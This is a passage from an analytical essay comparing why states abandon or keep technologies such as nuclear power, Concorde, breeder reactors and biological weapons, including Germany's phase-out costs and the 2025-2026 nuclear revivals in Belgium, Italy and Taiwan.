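Germany also went ahead with its exit despite an energy crisis. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and cut gas supplies, the government kept the last three reactors running for an extra three and a half months, until 15 April 2023. By then about two-thirds of Germans opposed closing them. The owners did not want another extension, because they had reassigned staff, ended contracts with suppliers and run down their fuel.

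### How protest became policy

Chernobyl had very different effects in different countries. Italy left nuclear power, Sweden kept to its slow timetable for doing so, and West Germany started a new reactor at Brokdorf less than six months after the accident. All three governments learned much the same thing about reactors from Chernobyl, so the difference must have come largely from domestic politics.

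West German protesters had few ways to influence decisions from inside the political system. No established party opposed nuclear power in the 1970s, and the constitution did not provide for a national referendum on it. Kirchhof draws on the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt, who argued that closed political systems push movements towards confrontation, while open ones absorb them. Denmark had a more open system, and in 1974 its parliament postponed a decision on reactors to allow a public debate, which the state helped to fund. In 1985, before Denmark had built any commercial plants, parliament dropped nuclear power from the country's energy plans.

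Germany's electoral system gave the protesters another way to influence policy, since any party with 5% of the vote can enter parliament. Once the Greens were winning left-wing votes, the Social Democrats had a reason to change their position. They had already begun to argue among themselves about nuclear power in the late 1970s, and after losing office in 1982 they no longer had to defend it. In August 1986, four months after Chernobyl, their party conference called for an exit within ten years. They could not act on it until 1998, when they formed a coalition government with the Greens.

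The politics were different after Fukushima because the party in power had supported nuclear energy. The tsunami in Japan did not make German reactors any more dangerous, but Merkel had just chosen to run old reactors for longer and now had to defend that choice during a state election campaign. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, notes that the government made no cost-benefit assessment and expected the public to accept the decision.

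Comparative studies find that party competition played a large part in these reversals. A chapter in Müller and Thurner's *Phasing-out and Phasing-in*, a book on nuclear policy across Europe, calls Austria's exit a "party competition accident" that turned into "state doctrine". That seems fair, since the People's Party wanted to embarrass Kreisky and ended up helping to ban a technology it supported. The book's chapter on Germany links that country's policy reversals to changes in the party system, which fits the rise of the Greens.

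Kirchhof's volume finds that people in all five of its countries had similar worries about nuclear power, chiefly health, safety, the environment and cost, but differed in how far they accepted it. It attributes much of the difference to trust in governments and companies. When Sweden's nuclear waste company dealt openly with local people, two towns that already had nuclear plants competed to host its waste store. At Gorleben in Germany, where politicians chose the site without comparable dialogue, protests lasted for decades. This comparison is suggestive, but the Swedish towns also stood to gain jobs from an industry they knew. All five countries had also decided against nuclear power at some point, and the volume deliberately left out Britain and France, which continued. It therefore cannot show whether low trust distinguishes countries that abandon nuclear power from those that keep it.

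### Were the plants uneconomic anyway?

Nuclear power was in commercial trouble well before most of these exits. Swedish planners cut their forecasts of energy demand in the mid-1970s. Austria froze plans for a second plant in 1975, officially for economic reasons, though an election was also approaching. Germany began building its last three reactors in 1982, four years before Chernobyl. New plants have since become harder to justify. Clean Energy Wire cites an estimate of 15.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for nuclear electricity, compared with 4.9 cents for solar and 4.1 for wind, although the comparison leaves out the cost of backup for when there is little sun or wind.

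These figures explain why companies stopped ordering reactors, but not why anyone would close an existing one. Most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the plant. Jarvis and colleagues put the running cost of a German reactor at about $10 per megawatt-hour, while the average wholesale price of electricity was $41.80 in 2017. At those prices, a 1,300-megawatt reactor running 80% of the time would produce about 9.1 million megawatt-hours a year and earn roughly $290 million more than its running costs, before fixed costs such as staff. Older reactors would also have needed refurbishment, which Keppler, in *Impacts of German Nuclear Phase-Out*, put at €8.5 billion for all 17, a small sum compared with the value of the electricity they would have produced.

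The uselessness explanation works better for the later closures in Sweden. The government closed only the two reactors at Barsebäck. Owners closed four more between 2015 and 2020 for economic reasons, when electricity was cheap and the state taxed reactors on their capacity. But safety requirements added to the costs. After Fukushima, Sweden's regulator required any reactor that ran beyond 2020 to have an independent system for cooling its core, and the owners of the four oldest reactors decided not to pay for it. In cases like this, the hazard ends the programme by raising its costs, and listing only "economic reasons" leaves that out. Protest can also raise costs by delaying construction while interest on the loans builds up.

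The substitutes help to explain how quickly each country left.

| Country | Decision | Nuclear share of electricity at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Referendum, 1978 | None | The plant never started |
| Italy | Referendum, 1987 | Under 5% before Chernobyl | Last reactors closed for good by 1990 |
| Germany | Laws of 2002 and 2011 | Between a quarter and a third | Last reactors closed in 2023 |
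| Sweden | Referendum, 1980 | About a quarter, and over 40% by 1985 | Six of 12 reactors closed by the end of 2020 |

Austria had hydropower and could burn more fossil fuel. Italy imported electricity and converted the site at Montalto di Castro to burn oil and gas. Germany had a large coal industry, and later wind and solar power. Sweden had already dammed most of the rivers it was willing to dam, and had little coal or gas of its own. Swedish voters chose a phase-out in 1980, but their governments never found a replacement for all of the nuclear electricity. S, as defined in the first section, was high in Austria and low in Sweden.

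Substitutes made it affordable to abandon nuclear power, but Germany had coal throughout the decades when it was building reactors, so coal alone cannot explain why it stopped using them. Fear of accidents drove the political change that led Germany to give them up.

### What Germany's exit cost

Jarvis and colleagues estimated the effect of closing ten German reactors between 2011 and 2017. They needed to know which power plants had run more because of the closures. Comparing the years before and after would not have isolated this effect, because fuel prices also changed and wind and solar power grew rapidly.

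They trained a machine learning model on data from 2015 to 2017 to predict each power plant's hourly output from electricity demand, weather, fuel costs and details of the plant. They then used it to predict output for 2010 to 2017 twice, once with the closures and once as if the closed reactors had kept running at about 80% of capacity. The difference between the two predictions is their estimate of the closures' effect.

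On average, nuclear output was 53 terawatt-hours a year lower than it would have been without the phase-out. Hard coal supplied more than half of the replacement, and imports and gas most of the rest. To estimate the resulting deaths, the researchers multiplied each plant's extra output by its emission rates for sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles, then applied existing estimates of the harm such pollution does to health. This gave about 1,100 additional deaths a year. They valued each death at $7.9 million, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying.

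| Effect of the closures | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Higher running costs and imports | $1.6 billion |
| Climate damage from 36 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide | $1.8 billion |
| Deaths from air pollution | $8.7 billion |
| Illness from air pollution | $0.2 billion |
| Lower accident risk and less waste | −$0.2 billion |
| Total, allowing for rounding | $12.2 billion |

The total is sensitive to the assumptions. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from pollution monitors near the plants instead of reported emissions, the cost of the deaths fell by half, to $4.3 billion, though this method counted only people living within 20 kilometres. Valuing a life at $3 million reduced the total to $6.4 billion. The journal version, published two years later (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), replaces the $12 billion with a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Deaths from air pollution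 are still most of the cost, but the figure of 1,100 comes from the earlier version and may be too high.

Defenders of the exit point out that German emissions fell anyway. Ramana and Delumeau (2020) cite a drop from 940 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990 to 620 million in 2019, and Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019) makes a similar case. The drop shows that a country can cut nuclear power and emissions together, but it does not refute the estimate that pollution would have fallen further if the reactors had stayed open.

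A better objection is that the exit caused the growth of renewable energy. Rainer Baake, who helped write the first exit law, told Clean Energy Wire that the same government passed its renewable energy law in 2000 to stop fossil fuels from replacing the reactors. Renewables then grew from 6% of German electricity consumption to 46% in 2020. Jarvis and colleagues tested a modest version of this argument. If the 2011 decision added 30 terawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year by 2017, the cost falls from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. Someone who credits the exit with most of the boom would subtract much more. But Germany could have subsidised wind and solar power while keeping its reactors, which was roughly Merkel's plan in 2010.

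The European Union also caps total carbon emissions from power stations, so extra emissions in Germany may have led to lower emissions elsewhere. That would reduce the climate damage in the table, but people near German coal plants would still have breathed the extra pollution.

Jarvis and colleagues put a low value on avoiding nuclear accidents. They assume that the exit brought the closures forward by about ten years, and they add up its costs from 2011 to 2032. At $12 billion a year, these come to about $250 billion. A high estimate for the cost of Fukushima is $750 billion, so the exit would break even if Germany had faced a one-in-three chance of an accident that bad within those 21 years. With the lower cost estimates published in 2022, the break-even chance would be roughly 10% to 25%.

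By one estimate, the world has an even chance of a Fukushima-scale accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so if they were of average risk, its chance of such an accident over 21 years was at most about 1%. A voter could still reasonably want to avoid a disaster that might empty a city, even if that meant more expected deaths. But the gap in expected deaths is large enough that the exit probably did more harm than it prevented, at least in its first years.

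A government estimating H, the harm that stopping would prevent, has to subtract the harm done by the substitute. On these estimates, H was negative for Germany, but hardly anyone did that subtraction in 2011. Jarvis told Grist, in *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, that the debate had been about electricity prices and carbon emissions, with air pollution "a second order consideration at best." In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the exit. Nobody can say which deaths a particular coal plant caused, whereas a reactor accident is an identifiable event.

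Coal also had more influential defenders. Clean Energy Wire notes that mining had employed people in several German states for about 200 years, and that its workers had considerable political influence. The companies that lost reactors also owned coal and gas plants, which earned more after the reactors closed. According to Jarvis and colleagues, this probably softened the companies' opposition to the nuclear exit. Germany did not agree on an end date for coal power until 2020, when it chose 2038.

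## States that continued despite similar evidence

Britain and France saw the same nuclear accidents as Germany and Italy, but both still run nuclear power stations. Countries like these matter because a list of abandonments cannot show what causes abandonment. A condition helps to explain why sponsors stopped only if it was absent, or weaker, where sponsors carried on. For example, if eight out of ten cancelled programmes had gone far over budget, but so had eight out of ten surviving ones, the overruns would not help to explain the cancellations.

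Studying only the technologies that governments abandoned creates selection bias. This is hard to avoid because cancellations produce votes, inquiries and memoirs, while programmes that continue attract less attention. One remedy is to compare decisions that rested on similar facts, such as Nixon's choice to keep chemical weapons while giving up biological ones. Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret, since countries differ in many ways and researchers usually pick them because their choices differed.

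### Concorde and the Tu-144

Concorde had most of the faults of the American supersonic transport. Its sonic boom kept it from flying supersonically over land, it was loud at airports, and payload made up only about 6% of its 400,000 pounds, compared with the 10% that Kennedy had specified for the American aircraft.

British ministers knew that the economic case for Concorde was weak when they approved it in November 1962. Owen's *Concorde* (2002), a history based on Cabinet papers, reports that a ministerial committee thought the project could not be justified on normal economic grounds. A Treasury minister worried that neither the manufacturers nor BOAC, the state airline, would invest their own money. But the committee also thought the project could raise British and French prestige, and feared that rejecting it might end Britain's production of large airliners.

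Britain's commitment to a supersonic airliner with France grew as officials drafted the agreement. In July 1962 the draft covered only further studies, with a Treasury limit of £50,000. By early November it covered designing an aircraft, and the version that the two governments signed on 29 November covered designing and producing one. The UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963) has seven short articles, which require the two countries to share the work, spending and proceeds equally and do not mention withdrawal. Hansard (1973) records a minister confirming that the treaty had no break clause.

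The omission mattered within two years. Harold Wilson's Labour government took office in October 1964 with a large balance-of-payments deficit and wanted to cancel Concorde. In public it said that it had only asked France for an urgent review, according to Hansard (1964). Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister, gave his colleagues five options:

- break the treaty and accept the "political odium";
- persuade France to settle for a £3 million research programme;
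- renegotiate the treaty to cover only two prototypes;
- bring in Germany and Italy;
- join France in proposing a three-way project to the United States.

Britain could not cancel without France's consent unless it broke the treaty, and France did not want to cancel. Ministers also learned that a country that withdrew from a treaty could face heavy financial penalties. According to *A Treaty too Far?*, a study of the episode, the winning argument was that cancelling would probably cost more than continuing. In January 1965 Jenkins told Parliament that Britain would stand by the treaty. The treaty lowered C, the extra cost of continuing as defined in the first section, because leaving now had a cost too.

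Three months later, the same government cancelled the TSR-2, an expensive strike aircraft that Britain was developing alone. The comparison is imperfect because Britain could plan to buy American F-111s instead, but it suggests that ministers were willing to disappoint the aircraft industry when doing so did not also break a promise to France.

The treaty is a weaker explanation for what happened later. Lawyers advised that Britain could leave safely if both governments agreed that circumstances had fundamentally changed. By early 1974 a joint committee of officials had concluded that this condition was met, since the market for Concorde had virtually disappeared. Yet in July Wilson and President Giscard d'Estaing agreed to complete the 16 production aircraft already in hand and build no more. By then Concorde had been flying for five years, and much of the money had been spent. The minister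 responsible, Tony Benn, also represented part of Bristol, where workers assembled the British aircraft.

Concorde's financial results were as bad as American critics of supersonic airliners would have predicted. Ministers had expected development to cost £150 million to £170 million. Hansard (1980) puts the cost at £1,134 million, unadjusted for inflation. By the end of 1979, British manufacturers had also spent £366 million on production and received £146 million from sales and leases. French manufacturers had spent 3,386 million francs and received 1,552 million. Revenue in both countries therefore covered less than half the cost of production alone.

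In 1962 the aviation minister predicted sales of at least 150 to 170 Concordes. By 1967, 16 airlines had taken 74 options, but these were only places in the delivery queue, and the head of the British manufacturer called them "phoney orders." Pan American gave up its options in January 1973, and the rest of the market collapsed. BAE Systems' *BAC Concorde* lists 20 aircraft, including prototypes, of which 14 entered service. The two governments in effect gave seven each to British Airways and Air France.

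Opponents of the American aircraft needed to win over only one house of Congress. A British government with a majority could normally count on the House of Commons for support, and Owen finds that repeated inquiries by parliamentary committees had little apparent effect. One of those committees complained in 1973 that the British and French governments had committed to finishing Concorde in a single stage, with no points at which they could stop.

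Britain and France hurried Concorde's development because they were competing with the United States, but they continued after the American project ended in 1971. Competition is therefore a poor explanation of why they continued for so long.

The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, first flew in December 1968, two months before Concorde. One broke up at the Paris air show in 1973, killing six people on board and eight on the ground, according to Travel Radar's *The One and Only Concorde Part Two*. The Soviet government kept developing the aircraft for several more years, but shortly after another Tu-144 crashed during a test, it ended passenger service in 1978 with only 55 flights completed. The government had no foreign partner to compensate and faced no elected opposition, which shows that a state can give up a prestige project without pressure from hostile voters.

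### Nuclear power in Britain and Germany

*Comparing Nuclear Power Trajectories in Germany And the UK* (Johnstone and Stirling, 2015) tests rival explanations for why Germany decided to abandon nuclear power while Britain planned new reactors. Johnstone and Stirling divided nine criteria from earlier research into 30 more detailed measures. For each criterion, they asked which country was more likely to abandon nuclear power, all else being equal.

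| Criterion | Main difference | Country more likely to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity market | Britain left more to private investors | Britain |
| Nuclear share of electricity | 25% in Germany, 19% in Britain | Britain |
| Nuclear industry | Germany had 25% of civil nuclear patents, Britain 2% | Britain |
| Renewable resources | Britain had 40% of Europe's wind potential | Britain |
| Renewable energy industry | Mostly stronger in Germany | Germany, slightly |
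| Military nuclear activity | Britain had warheads and nuclear submarines | Unclear |
| Political institutions | Germany had proportional voting and powerful states | Germany |
| Protest and public opinion | Germany had larger protests | Germany |
| Quality of democracy | Germany scored higher in three rankings | Germany |

The four criteria about markets, industry and natural resources all predicted that Britain, not Germany, would abandon nuclear power. Germany was giving up a stronger nuclear industry than the one Britain wanted to revive, and Britain had better wind resources to replace nuclear power. The peer-reviewed version, *Comparing nuclear trajectories in Germany and the United Kingdom* (Johnstone and Stirling, 2019), also concludes that broad political differences fit the outcome better than the state of the energy industry.

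However, the comparison applies nine criteria to only two countries, so several explanations fit equally well, and Johnstone and Stirling acknowledge that they have found only a correlation. Their emphasis on the quality of democracy is the least convincing part of their argument. Finland came second in one of their rankings and had Greens in government from 1995, but it still built new reactors. Germany's voting system, which helped the Greens enter parliament, is a more specific explanation.

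Public hostility alone does not explain why Germany abandoned nuclear power and Britain did not. In polls from 1982, 52% of Germans favoured new nuclear power, compared with 34% of Britons. A few months after Chernobyl, 70% of Germans and 75% of Britons opposed it. Very large protests also failed to stop nuclear programmes in France, Spain and India.

The study also compares policies rather than results. Germany has since closed its reactors. Britain continued to promote nuclear power, but it has not completed a new reactor since 1995 and has closed most of its old ones.

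### The military connection

Johnstone and Stirling left open whether military needs had kept Britain attached to nuclear power. Their later paper with Cox, *Understanding the Intensity of UK Policy Commitments to Nuclear Power* (2016), argues that they had. Nuclear submarines need specialised engineers, suppliers and research, and a civil industry helps to sustain all three. According to the University of Sussex's *British attachment to nuclear submarines drives bias towards nuclear power*, a defence policy document discussed using civil nuclear spending to "mask" some of the submarines' costs.

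French leaders have been more open about the connection. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Hidden military implications of ‘building back’ with new nuclear in the UK* quotes President Emmanuel Macron saying in 2020, "without civilian nuclear, no military nuclear".

The international evidence is weaker. Stirling and Johnstone (2018), in *A Global Picture of Industrial Interdependencies Between Civil and Military Nuclear Infrastructures*, note that the five largest declared plans for new reactors were in China, Russia, India, the United States and Britain, all of which have nuclear weapons. They call this evidence circumstantial. Four of those countries are also among the world's largest users of electricity, and the paper's figures cover what governments said they would build, which is often far more than they build. Britain is the most interesting case because its size does not explain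 such large plans.

If the military explanation is right, cheap wind power is only a partial substitute for a reactor, because it supplies electricity but gives engineers no training for work on nuclear submarines. The sponsor's V then includes a military benefit that an energy ministry's calculations would leave out. But military value does not protect every nuclear technology from being abandoned, since the United States and France both had nuclear weapons when they gave up their large breeder reactors.

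### Four countries and three shocks

In *Same events, different trajectories*, Dei, Locatelli and colleagues studied how Britain, France, Germany and Italy responded to the 1970s oil crisis, Chernobyl and Fukushima. They coded 266 documents by theme, refined the results in workshops with 12 and then 18 nuclear experts, and identified 21 factors that helped national programmes resist change or made them vulnerable. These include political support, public money, media coverage and a strong supply chain.

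The paper's main conclusion is that the effect of a shock depends on the condition of the nuclear programme beforehand. France and Italy both relied heavily on oil in 1973, at 69% and 75% respectively. After that year's oil shock, France built reactors rapidly because it had a state-owned utility, standard designs, public finance and a government that could act quickly. Italy, with a weaker industry and more divided politics, did not expand its nuclear programme in the same way. After Chernobyl, French officials blamed Soviet mismanagement and reassured the public that France's system was better, while Italian politicians followed public opinion.

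A fixed national character cannot explain which countries supported nuclear power, because the groupings changed from one shock to the next. France and Germany invested heavily in it after the oil crisis, while Britain and Italy did less. After the accidents, France and Britain kept nuclear power, while Germany and Italy abandoned it. Germany's strong start did not protect its programme from later political change.

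The study relies on secondary sources, and Dei and colleagues picked the four countries because their outcomes differed. They identified the 21 factors after those outcomes were known, so they risk the circular reasoning of treating a programme's survival as evidence that it was strong. They say that Germany has elements of direct democracy, although no national referendum decided its exit from nuclear power. They also leave military links for future research. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear research programme, funded the work, which may be relevant to its emphasis on how to make nuclear programmes more resilient.

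Johnstone and Stirling attribute Germany's exit from nuclear power to better democracy, while Dei and colleagues put more weight on public fear and hostile media coverage. Both studies nonetheless find that governments continued with nuclear power where its opponents had less influence over decisions.

### Breeders in Russia, India and China

Russia has run fast reactors far longer than any Western country. Its BN-600 has supplied electricity since 1980 and the larger BN-800 since 2015, and both were still in service in 2026. The BN-600 has mostly used enriched uranium, so it is better evidence that sodium-cooled power stations can work than that breeding fuel is economical. It also had more than a dozen sodium fires in its early decades. Japan's Monju never recovered from one fire, which suggests that the operator's reputation and the government's tolerance mattered more than the fires.

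Breeders have economic problems in Russia too. In 2015 the country's nuclear operator postponed a larger one, partly because of doubts about whether it could compete with ordinary reactors, though the government later revived the plan for the 2030s. Russia plausibly continues because its state-owned nuclear industry wants to reuse spent fuel and sell reactors abroad, and because its political system makes it hard for outsiders to challenge the industry's budget. Military need is a weaker explanation, because Russia already had more weapons plutonium than it wanted and intended the BN-800 partly to dispose of some.

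India has a better fuel-security argument for breeders. It has little uranium but plenty of thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into fuel, and it planned to use breeders as a step towards using thorium. After India's nuclear test in 1974, foreign suppliers largely stopped nuclear sales to it until 2008. Ordinary reactors were therefore a poorer substitute for breeders in India than in the United States, although they became a better one once India could import uranium.

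India's 500 MW prototype breeder reactor at Kalpakkam was due to be ready in 2010, but engineers were still starting it up in 2026. Its estimated cost has roughly doubled from the original 35 billion rupees, and critics calculate that its electricity will cost about 80% more than electricity from India's heavy-water reactors. A breeder's uranium blanket can produce plutonium well suited to weapons, and the government refused to open the plant to international inspection, so India kept a military option as well as a source of fuel.

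China has built two 600 MW breeder reactors at Xiapu, on its south-east coast. Outside analysts believe the first began operating in 2023, but China has published little about its performance or cost. China describes the reactors as civilian and wants to rely less on imported uranium. The US Defense Department suspects that some of their plutonium will go into new warheads. China stopped publishing annual figures for its civilian plutonium after 2017, which makes the suspicion harder to dismiss but does not prove it.

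### Conditions that separate leavers from stayers

| Condition | Supersonic airliners | Nuclear power | Breeders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor economics | Both leavers and stayers | New plants were expensive for both | Both |
| Known hazards | Both | Both | Both |
| Good substitute | Both | Both, though weaker in France | Both, though weaker in India |
| Opponents able to block the programme | In the United States | In Germany and Italy | In the United States and Germany |
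| A purpose the substitute could not serve | Concorde kept a promise to France | Submarines and weapons in Britain and France | Possibly weapons in India and China |

Both the governments that abandoned a technology and those that continued faced poor economics and known hazards. These problems may be necessary for an exit, because a sponsor rarely gives up something cheap, safe and useful, but governments can tolerate them for decades. The availability of substitutes only partly distinguishes the two groups, since some governments continued despite having alternatives. Britain and France kept Concorde when they could have bought ordinary airliners, and Russia kept its fast breeder reactors despite having plenty of uranium and gas.

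The ability of opponents to block a programme fits the cases better. France is a useful test because it kept its ordinary reactors but closed its Superphénix breeder when the Greens joined the government. There are exceptions. India's breeder survived even though the country is a democracy with a history of anti-nuclear protest, and the Soviet Union gave up the Tu-144 without any such pressure. The means to block a programme matter only if someone wants to use them, and a government with full control can still decide to abandon one.

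A purpose that no substitute could serve also helps to explain why some sponsors stayed, but it is easier to identify once researchers know which programmes to look at. Having foreign partners did not always create such a purpose, since Germany abandoned Kalkar and France closed Superphénix although both projects had them. The Concorde treaty was unusual because it committed two governments to production before either knew what the aircraft would cost.

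Some states that continued with a technology abandoned it later. In 2015, Johnstone and Stirling counted Taiwan among the places where mass protest had failed to end nuclear power. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025.

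## Reversals, revivals and secret continuation after abandonment

In November 2026, after 18 months without nuclear power, Taiwan's voters rejected the policy that had closed its reactors. The United States has stayed out of biological weapons for 57 years, although the Soviet Union violated the treaty banning them for about two decades. How long an exit lasts seems to depend mostly on what happens to the substitute and how much of the old technology remains.

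### The Soviet programme after 1972

At the end of 1971, when the Biological Weapons Convention was almost ready for signature, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg (2014), a historian of the programme, counts 40 to 50 sites in testimony to Congress titled *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Many belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that passed as civilian. Other factories were kept ready for mass production if a major war seemed likely. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest programme of its kind.

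Other countries could not check compliance because American and Soviet negotiators had removed whatever verification provisions the British draft contained. Leitenberg notes that they also removed the draft's ban on research.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk after maintenance staff failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a leak from the plant but disagreed about what it proved. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* (1980), most agencies saw a "high probability" that the plant was still making biological agents. The State Department thought the evidence inadequate.

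Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had lobbied Kissinger in 1969, doubted the American account for years but changed his mind after visiting Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. His team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Outsiders took 15 years to settle the cause of an accident that killed dozens of people in a large city, and they had much less chance of detecting a laboratory that had no accident.

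Better evidence came from a defector, the institute director Vladimir Pasechnik, who fled to Britain in October 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) contains translated Kremlin papers that show officials deciding to keep up the cover story anyway. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow to close the programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, by Leitenberg's count. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, but talks on inspecting the military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed to foreigners in 2014.

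The United States had also undermined its own renunciation. After November 1969 the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a secret American programme was continuing, and they stopped only in 1971. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and his co-author suggested these stories led the Soviets to make more anthrax. Leitenberg later told Congress that the stories had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the Convention. Both claims could be true, since a false report might change how much anthrax a state makes without changing whether it violates the Convention.

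### Why Washington did not resume

The United States did not go back to making germ weapons, either when it suspected its rival was cheating or when it was sure. Yet this was almost exactly the situation the race argument warns about: one state had stopped, its rival was cheating on an enormous scale, and nobody could verify compliance.

The most likely reason is that the arguments of 1969 still applied. A larger Soviet programme made vaccines and detectors more valuable, but it did not make retaliating with germs more useful, and the substitutes were as good in 1990 as they had been under Nixon.

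Ronald Reagan's record on chemical weapons supports this reading. His administration accused the Soviet Union of cheating at Sverdlovsk and of helping its allies to use toxins in Southeast Asia, though investigators never substantiated the toxin claim. It restarted production of chemical weapons, which the armed forces wanted, but responded to the biological threat by spending more on defence against it. The president and the rival were the same in both cases, but the comparison is weakened by a difference in law. No treaty prohibited making nerve gas, whereas making germ weapons would have broken the Convention, which the United States had ratified in 1975, and ruined its case against Moscow.

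The United States was also less exposed than its allies. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviets had a germ warhead for long-range missiles, and Soviet aircraft could not have delivered the weapons to any part of the continental United States except Alaska. The likely targets were in Europe and China. American officials did not know all this at the time, but the outcome would be more impressive if the country that showed restraint had been the main target.

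### Belgium buys back its reactors

Nuclear power has been much easier to bring back, because its main substitute in several countries was imported fuel.

Belgium passed its nuclear phase-out law in January 2003, when the Greens were in government. It limited the country's seven reactors to 40 years of operation and banned new ones. Turki (2026), in *Belgium seeks nationalization of nuclear power plants*, attributes the law to safety concerns. Reactors had produced more than half of Belgium's electricity in the 1990s, so the country needed a very large substitute. Parliament was already granting older reactors ten-year extensions in 2013 and 2015.

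The government retreated again after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 drove up the price of gas. It agreed with the reactors' owner, the French company Engie, to run the two newest reactors until 2035. According to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026), the state took a half share in each and assumed Engie's liability for nuclear waste in return for €15 billion.

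Belgium's parliament repealed the 2003 nuclear phase-out law in May 2025, too late to keep some of the older reactors open. Tihange 1 closed that September and Doel 2 a couple of months later, leaving only the two newest reactors running.

War then broke out in Iran, and the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil and gas passes, was blockaded. Pacheco reports in *Belgium reopens the nuclear door in high-stakes deal with Engie* that electricity prices in Belgium rose by more than 50%. On 30 April 2026 the prime minister, Bart De Wever, signed a letter of intent to buy all seven reactors from Engie and take on their staff and the obligation to dismantle them. Engie would suspend dismantling in the meantime. De Wever said he wanted "less dependence on fossil fuel imports and more control over our own supply."

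The two sides have since missed deadlines on 1 October and 4 November, mainly because they disagree about the price. Their new deadline is 12 December. The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that De Wever has draft laws ready to nationalise the plants if the talks fail.

### Italy and Taiwan vote to return

After its 1987 referendum, Italy gave up its own nuclear plants and relied heavily on imported energy, including electricity from reactors in neighbouring countries. Its first attempt to return to nuclear generation ended in June 2011, three months after Fukushima, when 94% of voters rejected new reactors.

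Giorgia Meloni's government has now got further towards a return to nuclear energy. It justifies the change by citing climate targets, the insecurity that the war in Ukraine exposed, and rising demand for electricity, including from data centres (Zampano, 2026, *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*). Meloni promised "less dependence on foreign countries and less exposure to international crises" (Teleborsa, *Nucleare, il Senato approva in via definitiva il ddl delega*, in Italian).

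Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party took office in 2016 promising to close the island's reactors by 2025, as their 40-year licences expired. It planned to get half of Taiwan's electricity from imported liquefied natural gas. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that voters struck the phase-out from the law in 2018, but the government kept closing reactors. In May 2025, the opposition-majority legislature voted to allow reactors to run for 60 years. Days later, the government shut the last one, at Maanshan.

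In August 2025 a referendum on restarting Taiwan's Maanshan nuclear plant failed even though about 4.3 million people voted for it and 1.5 million against, because yes votes also had to reach a quarter of the electorate, or about 5 million. The main opposition party, the Kuomintang, then put a broader question to voters on 28 November 2026, the day of local elections. It argued that Taiwan needed nuclear power for a stable and affordable supply, particularly for its chip and AI industries.

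| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian parliament, May 2025 | 102 | 8 | 31 | Repeals the phase-out and the ban on new reactors |
| Italian Chamber of Deputies, June 2026 | 155 | 86 | 8 | Sends the nuclear bill to the Senate |
| Italian Senate, September 2026 | 81 | 51 | 7 | Lets the government write rules for new reactors |
| Taiwanese referendum, November 2026 (preliminary) | 7,434,677 | 4,557,768 | – | Rejects the "nuclear-free homeland" policy |

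The Taiwanese result is a smaller swing than it looks. Each side gained about three million votes compared with August 2025, so the share in favour fell from 74% to 62%. The questions were different, but the local elections probably brought out enough people to pass the threshold. ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026) quotes the political scientist Wei-hao Huang, who saw hardly any discussion of the issue in the campaign and thought the Kuomintang had used it to get its supporters to vote.

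None of these votes requires anyone to build a reactor. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains that the Italian law neither authorises plants nor chooses sites, and gives the government 12 months to write detailed rules. World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026) reports that the French reactor developer Nuward and its partners hope to have a small reactor running in Italy by 2035. Opponents could call another referendum before then.

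Taiwan's Maanshan nuclear plant could restart in about two years, but the cabinet first requires assured safety, a solution for the waste, and social consensus. Belgium is the only one of the three countries with reactors in operation, and those reactors already had permission to run until 2035.

### Supersonic flight and nuclear engines

Some abandoned aerospace technologies have also attracted new interest, but their substitutes have mostly stayed good, and the revivals have been weaker.

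The United States has banned civil supersonic flight over land since 1973. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban within 180 days and to set noise limits in its place, with a final rule due by mid-2027. Engineers have made some progress in reducing the sonic booms that annoyed residents of Oklahoma City. NASA's X-59, which first flew in October 2025, has a long, thin shape meant to soften the boom to a thump. Another method is to fly only slightly faster than sound at high altitude, so that the shock wave bends upwards before it reaches the ground. Boom Supersonic did this with a small test aircraft in early 2025.

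Trump's order removes a prohibition but does not restore the subsidy that Congress refused in 1971. Boom has to finance its own airliner, and in December 2025 began selling gas turbines for AI data centres to help pay for it. No full-size successor to Concorde had flown by late 2026, and ordinary jets still meet nearly everyone's needs.

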